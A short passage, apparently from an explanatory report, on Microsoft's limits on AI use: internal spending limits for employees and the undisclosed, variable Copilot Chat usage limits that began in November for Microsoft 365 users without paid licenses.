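No new limit on Microsoft employees' AI use appears to have become public between September and early December, and the company doesn't seem to have announced whether divisions met their targets.

A fall in reported spending would not prove that the limits worked, because OpenAI's August price cut made the same work on Sol cheaper. Judging the limits would require comparing how many tokens employees used, which models they used, and what work they completed with AI.

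Microsoft did introduce limits for customers in November, when it began to restrict some Copilot Chat features for people whose employers have Microsoft 365 but haven't bought them a Copilot license. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* that the limits applied to organizations with up to 2,000 Microsoft 365 seats from November 2 and to larger ones from November 9.

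These customers have less information than Microsoft's employees do. The company doesn't publish the thresholds, and a customer's administrators can't see or change them. The thresholds can also vary during the day, perhaps because Microsoft tightens them when its chips are busiest.
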